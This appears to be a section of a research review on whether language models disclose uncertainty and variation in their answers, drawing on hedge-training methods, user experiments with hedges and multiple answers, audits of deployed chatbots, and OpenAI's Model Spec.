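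Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", but in a different sense. Their score measures how surprised a reader would be on learning whether the answer was correct, not whether the answer reflects what the model would say next time. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the same three models that measured the hedges for the dictionary judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The researchers compared these models' judgments with human ratings, but the improvement for human readers could be smaller. A company using the method would also have to pay for 20 responses for each one it shows.

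### A report or a manner of speaking?

In hedge rewriting, software outside the model counts the samples, and the hedge is based on that count. The source of a trained model's hedges is less clear. The model might draw on its own uncertainty, or it might have learned which questions tend to be hard and adopted a cautious tone for those.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning offers some evidence against the simplest form of imitation, in which the question alone determines the hedge. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, the tuned model usually named Woody Allen, with hedges such as "very likely", but one sample gave a different name and called it "almost impossible". However, the hedge also varied when the answer stayed the same. Of four printed samples that named Allen, one said "certain", two said "very likely" and one said "quite likely". A user who asks only once can't see this variation.

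Jenane and colleagues measured this more directly. After training with their method, the model's stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the target computed from its samples, compared with 0.52 after training on right and wrong answers and 0.03 for the original model. But questions that draw varied answers from one model probably draw varied answers from others too, so a model could achieve a similar correlation just by judging which questions are difficult.

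Further experiments would separate the explanations better. The easiest is a control that trains a copy of the model on the same hedges, shuffled among the answers. The copy's score would show how much a cautious style alone adds. Another experiment would compare two tuned models on questions that one model answers consistently and the other doesn't. If each model's hedges match its own resampled answers better than they match the other model's, the general difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

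The strongest test would change how uncertain the model is without training it to hedge differently. Researchers could teach a tuned model a set of equally obscure invented facts, giving it one consistent version of some and conflicting versions of others, with no hedges in the new text. A model whose hedging reflects its uncertainty should then state the consistent facts firmly and hedge the rest, while a model that has only learned to be careful with obscure topics would treat them alike.

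### When every sample is the same

None of the methods that base hedges on how much a model's samples agree can help with Question 2, where the model always answers A but experts are evenly split. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning could even make the answer worse. Because all ten samples agree, every training example would read "It is certain that A", whereas the original model said only "A".

Multi-answer training could teach a model to name B as well as A if someone supplied a list of the positions that experts hold. The basic reward for naming both would then be 2. The confidences would be misleading, however, because each one measures the chance that an answer is on the list. A well-trained model would give A and B 100 percent each, however many experts held each view. To convey an even split, the model would have to be trained to predict the share of experts who hold each view.

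Verbalized sampling doesn't need such a list, and it may well produce B, given how much variety it recovered in the Tulu poems. Someone would still need to check the percentages for A and B against a survey. In most chatbots, the user would also have to know to ask for multiple answers with percentages, unless the company included that request in the chatbot's standing instructions.

Developers can also widen the distribution of answers itself. *PRISM* (2026) describes training that lets a developer draw out a model's alternative answers on demand, and reports that this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If applied to Question 2, such training might lead the model to give half of users A and the other half B. Each user would still see one unqualified answer, with no sign that other users got a different one. The developer could disclose this variation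 by fitting hedges to the model's samples, but only after widening the distribution.

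## Experiments with users: what readers infer and what disclosure changes

A hedge or a list of alternatives is useful only if it helps readers decide which answers to act on. Some experiments ask people how much they trust a system, while others record whether they accept its answers. Higher trust isn't necessarily good, because the system may be wrong. People rely on a system well when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. A warning that makes people reject more answers, right and wrong alike, lowers trust without helping them tell which are which.

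### Can readers tell when a chatbot is unsure?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 native English speakers in the US to read language models' answers and estimate the probability that each was correct. Each participant saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

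In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information that readers didn't get from the wording.

The overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers included about as many questions on which the models' confidence was low as on which it was high, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to better performance would naturally have guessed too high. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because overestimating every answer's chance of being right by the same amount wouldn't affect it.

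The second experiment varied wording and length with another 179 people. The researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the model said it was surer. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a hedge. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and about nine for the bare replies. A long argument for A can therefore make A seem more certain, even when the chatbot would have argued for B or C in 40 of 100 conversations.

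Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The announcement by UC Irvine (2025) describes the hedges as linked to the model's confidence, but the researchers produced the match by selecting ratings afterward. No participant used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout.

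Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another source to find a better one.

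Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### Random hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. These responses were scripted from lightly edited Microsoft Copilot answers, and half were wrong.

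One group saw the responses without hedges. The researchers hedged a random half of the responses for two other groups, using the first person for one ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems"). The hedges therefore gave no information about which answers were right.

People who saw no hedges agreed with the system 80.9 percent of the time and answered 63.9 percent of the questions correctly. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8 percent and accuracy rose to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects. Agreement was 77.6 percent and accuracy was 67.9 percent, and neither differed significantly from the unhedged group in statistical tests. People who had no AI system were the most accurate, at 74.2 percent.

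The evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than it appears from these figures. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy when compared directly. In within-group comparisons, impersonal hedges reduced agreement by 14 percentage points and first-person hedges by 6.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants then answered correctly.

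| Type of hedge | System's answer | Correct without a hedge | Correct with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Random hedges could help because the system was wrong half the time and people could look things up. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, random hedges would improve accuracy only for a system that is right less than about 74 percent of the time, or about 57 percent for impersonal hedges. For hedging to help with a more accurate chatbot, the hedges would need to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

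People relied too much on wrong answers even when those answers were hedged. On the questions the AI system answered wrongly, participants without it were right 64.7 percent of the time, well above any figure for wrong answers in the table.

### Hedging the right answers and the wrong ones

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model has chosen.

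The 210 participants, all living in the UK, read recorded exchanges from the game instead of playing it. Taking the instructor's point of view, they said whether they would accept the model's move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The model had chosen the right piece only about 36 percent of the time. The researchers added descriptions and hedges to its messages, and each participant saw one version.

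| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't distinguish right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped them catch errors, although the messages sounded just as confident. Longer explanations didn't help readers this way in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, probably because readers had little to check them against. In the present experiment, participants could compare the description with the instruction.

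The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could place hedges perfectly, which no real chatbot can do. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Users accepted 34 percent of the hedged moves, compared with 59 percent when the same moves came with only a description. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79 to 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

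In a more realistic version, the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answer was spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Participants accepted those 13 right moves only 49 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without the hedge. They accepted wrong moves that got no hedge slightly more often than with descriptions alone (62 versus 56 percent).

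Poelitz and colleagues conclude that imperfect hedges can do more harm than good. People were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with perfectly placed ones. The evidence that they did worse than with no hedges is weaker, because that difference was not significant and the fall from 87 to 49 percent comes from only 13 moves.

It was also an unusually hard test of the model's uncertainty. About 64 percent of the moves were wrong, so about 64 percent of randomly placed hedges would have fallen on wrong moves, compared with 69 percent of the model's hedges. On these recordings, the model's stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Confidence scores for factual questions usually do much better, so hedges based on them might work considerably better too.

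The two hedging experiments are more compatible than the 2026 paper suggests. The paper reports that hedges did not improve accuracy in the medical experiment, but first-person hedges raised accuracy there by almost 9 points. In both experiments, people responded to hedges that contained little or no information. Whether this helped depended on how often the system was wrong and whether people had another way to find the answer.

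### Contradictions that readers can see

A user who gets one answer can't see whether another sample would have contradicted it, but can sometimes see that the answer contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions within a reply or between replies as a warning, and some became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer.

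In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They saw scripted responses attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of them were wrong. Participants could open any links in the responses but were told not to search the web themselves.

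Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent, and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the statement that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions seem to have made people less likely to agree. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the difference could partly reflect the three questions on which they occurred.

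Links to sources helped people be more selective about which answers they accepted. When answers came without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Those who did were more often correct, although people who choose to check may differ in other ways. A source can also reveal an error that the model always repeats, which more samples from the same model cannot do.

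People's beliefs about chatbots may affect how they react to contradictions. In a 604-person experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), some participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines. Watching it made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses when they looked up facts.

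### Ten answers instead of one

Showing several samples at once is the most direct way to disclose variation. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested this with 19 people at one university, nearly all graduate students. Each person saw responses to one question in three formats: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color. The researchers told them to imagine they had asked the question ten separate times.

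Questionnaires showed no significant effect of the format on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed. With only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. *Beyond One Output* cites the study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, a stronger claim than the results support.

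The interviews are more informative about how people interpret variation. One participant who saw ten answers to a logic puzzle was surprised at how often the model failed to give the same answer. Another tended to trust a single answer, but took many different ones to mean that "it has no idea what it's talking about". We would expect these reactions if single answers had been hiding the variation.

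Other participants drew different conclusions. One, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the differing answers showed a "really knowledgeable" system because they contained more facts, whether or not all were true. Another found the variation more human, since a person asked the same question ten times would also vary the details.

Agreement among answers could also mislead people. One participant asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and got ten answers with the same conclusion. They inferred that the model was very confident and might be drawing on a reliable source. Another participant said they wouldn't even check Google if they always got the same main answer. Jupiter is denser, but ten repetitions of a popular misconception would have looked just as convincing. For Question 2, the chatbot always answers A although experts are evenly split, so ten copies of A could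 mislead a reader more than one copy would.

A reader who picks the most common answer can also be wrong. The logic puzzle asked which of three people has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers, but Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, though two of those eight later conclude that it is Clarissa. Someone who read only the opening sentences and followed the majority would get it wrong.

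### Summaries and graphs of many answers

Reading ten full answers also takes time, especially for people who use screen readers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that compares image descriptions for blind and low-vision users. It collects three descriptions of an image from each of three AI models. It can list all nine, merge them into one ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta"), or summarize where they agree and disagree.

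In a study with 15 blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with a combination of the merged description and the summary as with a single description. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall. Fourteen preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary as their favorite format.

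This is the most encouraging result for showing several answers, because the study measured whether people could find doubtful claims as well as how they felt about the system. But the sample was small, and the participants had an unusually strong reason to want such a tool because they couldn't check the image by sight. The tool also combined three models, so a disagreement didn't necessarily mean any one model would change its answer.

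*Beyond One Output* (2026) introduces GROVE, which displays larger numbers of answers by drawing each one as a path through a graph of words. Paths overlap where answers share wording and split where they differ. For example, if a model keeps naming invented characters "Elara", many paths run through that name.

Three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, compared the graph with a plain list. People using the graph judged more accurately which of two sets of answers was more diverse. The list worked better for finding specific differences between sets and for understanding a single set. Participants said they would like both. The graph works best for fairly short answers with a similar structure, so it might show the range of one-sentence replies well but be less useful for long advice. The studies tested whether people could understand a distribution, but not whether they would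 then rely on a chatbot more wisely.

### Do users want to know?

The main practical objection to disclosure is that people like decisive answers. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced participants' desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called it "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. The people who rate answers for training also tend to mark down hedged answers, so a company that follows user ratings has a reason to leave hedges out.

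But not everyone shares this preference. Human judges usually preferred the answers produced with MetaFaith's longer hedging instructions, and nearly all the blind and low-vision participants wanted to see variations. People may dislike an answer that only sounds unsure but welcome one that shows which parts are uncertain.

Wanting to use a system less can also be reasonable. The medical system was wrong half the time, and people did better without it. First-person hedges made people more accurate but left their ratings of the system's ability and integrity about the same. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this benefit, and a company trying to maximize willingness to use the system would have removed the hedges.

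These experiments were too short to test another objection, that people who see hedges all the time will learn to ignore them over weeks of use. But hedges can affect how people perceive the answers around them. In the puzzle study, the perceived confidence of right moves without a hedge was 88.6 out of 100 when no messages contained hedges, and 77.9 when some of the wrong moves were hedged.

Readers also need to understand what a hedge is for, because people who read it as a legal disclaimer have less reason to check the answer. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment, 102 thought the system couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or make the system appear more human.

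Users' experience of a chatbot's accuracy may influence them more than its wording does. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. But users often don't find out whether a chatbot was right, so they can't learn how much weight its "probably" deserves. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment gave participants no feedback.

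### Questions without a correct answer

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so they provide little evidence about how readers respond when a chatbot gives one side of a real dispute. In the study by Swoopes and colleagues, however, four people considered a question about work-life balance. One noticed that the ten answers gave conflicting advice, such as keeping strict hours and being more flexible. Another trusted a larger set of answers more because it would always include something they approved of. Even when shown more views, that reader might choose the advice they already liked without considering the rest.

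Presenting both sides can also lower readers' confidence whether or not it is justified. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with different kinds of help. Those who saw explanations for and against a claim were less confident than those who saw retrieved passages, both when they judged correctly and when they judged wrongly. Ordinary explanations had a similar effect. Lower confidence is a drawback when a claim has a known answer and the reader has judged it correctly. Being less confident in A would be an improvement for Question 2, but a reader would still need to learn that experts are evenly split.

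## Audits of deployed chatbots and developers' stated rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers reached through a programming interface, or from answers that researchers scripted. In the chatbots people use every day, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The chatbot may also search the web and draw on stored details from earlier conversations. Each of these can change the answer and how sure it sounds. For example, a search may replace a guess with a fact from a current page, but the same search may find a different page tomorrow.

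Auditors test deployed chatbots by asking them questions and rating the replies. Their results can be compared with the rules developers publish for their own models.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, an independent UK fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and separates fact from opinion. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

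The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, in one of which the model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outright reversals therefore seem uncommon on questions like these.

When an answer changes from Sunday to Monday, the cause may be chance, an update to the chatbot, a new page in its search results, or a change in the correct answer. The order of the answers can help distinguish these causes. Suppose a chatbot gives A on 35 days and B on the other 35. If all the A's come first, an update is the likely cause, whereas a chatbot choosing at random each day would switch about 35 times. Asking several times on the same day would distinguish chance from the other causes more clearly.

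A chatbot that varies its answers without disclosing it is neither consistent nor transparent. If it answers A on Sunday and B on Monday, but says both times that it is unsure, it is inconsistent but has warned its users. A consistent chatbot can also be at fault, since it could repeat an old benefit rate every day for ten weeks. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

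### One answer for four nations

Full Fact found that several models gave a single broad answer to questions about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as if the rules in one part of the UK applied everywhere. Voters need photo ID at council elections in England but not in Scotland or Wales, so the answer "yes, you need photo ID" would be right for most people in the UK but wrong for someone in Glasgow.

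This is undisclosed narrowness. Unlike in Question 2, where experts disagree, nobody disputes the rules here. The question is ambiguous because the user hasn't said where they live. Asking it again may not reveal the ambiguity, since the chatbot could give the English rule every time, and the answer would then get a perfect faithfulness score.

The failure is also easier to prove and to fix than one-sidedness in a real dispute. An auditor can check official sources without deciding whose opinion counts, and the chatbot can ask where the user lives or give the rule for each country.

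A similar problem can arise with news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six commercial chatbots. The audit covered six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten web domains the chatbots cited most were primarily in English. English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall and among the top three for every region. Stanford HAI warns that such sources may differ from the original local reports in figures, quotations or emphasis.

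Wright and colleagues found that retrieval made models' claims more diverse, but the Stanford audit shows that the sources can still be mostly in one language. Readers can see from a citation where a figure came from, but not whether a Hindi report of the same event gave a different one.

### Answers about government services

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, studied how often models respond that they don't know. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers based on gov.uk, the UK government's website, then tested 11 models on samples of the questions. The models had no web search and ran at a temperature of zero, so the results are only indirect evidence about finished chatbots.

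A classifier flagged replies in which the model refused to answer, expressed uncertainty or set out opposing views. It did not flag ordinary disclaimers, such as advice to consult an expert. The share of flagged replies ranged from 0 to 1.6 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. Since the classifier also wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of valid answers, most of these rates are indistinguishable from zero. But the researchers counted a flag only when the classifier's confidence was at least 92.5 percent, so they may have missed some hedged replies.

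The accuracy score in the table runs from 0 to 1. A reply scores higher when the reference answer supports its claims and when it covers as many facts as the reference does. These results come from prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Replies flagged | Mean accuracy score | Median accuracy score | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 |
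| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 |

GPT-5.2's scores show why the lack of warnings matters. Half of its replies scored at least 0.96, but the mean was 0.81, so the other half must have averaged no more than 0.66. The classifier flagged only one of the 500 replies, so users would rarely have been explicitly warned that a reply was one of the weaker ones. A low score doesn't always mean a reply was false, because replies could also lose points for true information missing from the reference answer.

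In its summary of the research, the Open Data Institute wrote that all the models showed "extremely high variance", meaning that their accuracy differed from one question to another. A model could show high variance even if it gave the same reply each time a question was repeated, so the finding is not evidence of undisclosed variation in replies. The experiment could hardly have detected such variation anyway, because it used a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's replies.

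The length of the replies may add to the problem. Every model made more claims than the reference answers did, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors. The extra claims also give reason to doubt the accuracy scores. Claude Haiku 4.5's score implies that the judge, a small Llama model, found at least 77 percent of the claims in an average reply supported by a reference answer only about 500 characters long. Either many of the claims repeated one another or the judge accepted claims that the reference answer didn't support. However, the researchers reported strong agreement between the judge and human raters on a sample.

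Majithia and colleagues suggest that a company may put its business at risk if its chatbot openly admits it can be wrong. The benchmark can't test this explanation, but it fits the evidence that raters give hedged answers lower scores. Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said at the launch of the research that part of the danger is how much people trust plausible-sounding answers, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

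### Health answers that sound authoritative

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their audit was published in BMJ Open in April 2026. Two experts judged 30 percent of the replies somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

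Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and designed the prompts to push the models toward it. The results are therefore not error rates for ordinary health questions. The chatbots were also nearly two years old by the end of 2026.

The researchers' remark about tone is more relevant to hidden uncertainty than the percentages are. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) quotes their warning that chatbots can produce "authoritative-sounding but potentially flawed responses". A study would have to rate each reply's decisiveness separately from its accuracy to find out whether accurate replies have the same tone.

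The researchers also suggest that chatbots' answers may be narrow because their scientific material typically comes from free-to-read articles, which make up only 30 to 50 percent of published studies. A chatbot could summarize those articles accurately without indicating that it had left out half of the literature. But paywalled studies may often reach the same conclusions, so the percentage doesn't measure how much a reader misses.

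The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union produced a toolkit on errors in AI news answers to accompany a study of AI assistants. It lists "over-confident tone" separately from inappropriate sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and an assistant could have either fault without the other.

### Which chatbot did the auditor test?

Companies often object that an audit tested the wrong thing. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a trial, run before the daily benchmark started, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. OpenAI replied that tests through a programming interface don't reproduce the typical experience of using ChatGPT. Google said the trial had used outdated Gemini models through a channel meant for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact published both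 objections and acknowledged that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online.

Google's retest came after Full Fact contacted the company, so the website might have answered differently on the day of the original trial. But a model reached through a programming interface may lack the search results and instructions that shape a public chatbot's answers. This limitation applies even more strongly to laboratory studies of small open models.

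Testing the public chatbot doesn't remove the problem, because there may be no single public version. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that answers can change with factors including subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations. It also notes that developers regularly adjust their models. In *Can you trust AI?*, the consumer group Which? found that two Google products, the Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews shown above search results, behaved differently.

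Differences between users and products are another form of undisclosed variation. In the example of 100 conversations, chance alone produced the split between A, B and C, but in practice paying users might mostly get A and free users mostly B. Someone who checked an answer by asking again from the same account would then probably get the same answer and miss the variation. To detect it, an auditor would need several accounts in different places, with several fresh conversations on each.

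An audit of a deployed chatbot can measure how much its answers vary and whether their wording reflects that variation. It can't show whether the model had a signal of uncertainty that it left out. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone in Glasgow that they need photo ID for a council election. The model may have had no information about the Scottish rule, or had it and not used it. The search may have returned only a page about England, or the system prompt may have called for short answers. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the company's records of the search and the instructions, or access to the model's internal activity.

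### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The Spec's instructions have different levels of authority. Only OpenAI can set the top level, while users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines are weaker defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction.

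Expressing uncertainty ranked low in an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and places "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" at the higher user level. A request for short, decisive answers could therefore have removed a hedge. Under such a ranking, answering Question 1 with only "A" might break no firm rule, because A is the model's most common answer and stating it is not a lie.

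The later October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make informed decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, organizes its rules around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

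The value of being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, like faithful uncertainty, covers undisclosed variation but not undisclosed narrowness. The value of human agency gives a chatbot that always answers A a reason to mention when experts are split, because a person can't choose between positions they have never heard of. Earlier rules addressed contested topics more directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told models to avoid steering users with an agenda, and the earlier list of user-level rules included presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

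Under the October 2026 version, the model should also cover all the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification as needed, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). On the question of the four nations, a model that followed this rule would either ask where the user lives or set out the different requirements.

The new guidance on context could instead lead chatbots to hide uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, models should use what they know about a user to adjust their answers, and where possible do so silently or naturally. A chatbot with a stored note that the user lives in Cardiff can give just the Welsh rule, which is more useful than listing all four. But if the user has since moved to Bristol, they can't spot the mistake in a reply that doesn't mention Wales. Two people who ask the same question may also get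 different answers without learning why. Adding "in Wales" to the reply would solve both problems.

Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in practice to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so offer little help with hard cases. Disclosure involves many such cases; for example, a rule to be truthful about uncertainty doesn't settle whether a model that gives the same answer 90 percent of the time should hedge, or how much of a minority view to include in a two-sentence reply.

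Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. An auditor can check whether a single reply follows a specific rule, such as covering each reading of an ambiguous question, but judging a trait such as honesty requires many replies, including some to questions that no rule anticipated.

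### Checking the rules against the answers

Models may not follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 rules and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Training can also work against the rules, for example if a developer tells a model to express uncertainty but trains it with a reward model that scores hedged answers lower.

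*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six companies follow developers' written rules. It turned the rules into test prompts and used language models to judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. OpenAI's models tended to do better on rules about presenting varied political opinions, and GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice.

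These models are now old, and an average across many rules can be high even when performance is poor on the few about uncertainty. A judge can tell from a single reply whether it presents several opinions on a political question, or whether it answers "A" without a hedge, but not whether the model would have answered "B" the next time. Checking a rule about uncertainty therefore requires repeated answers to each test question.
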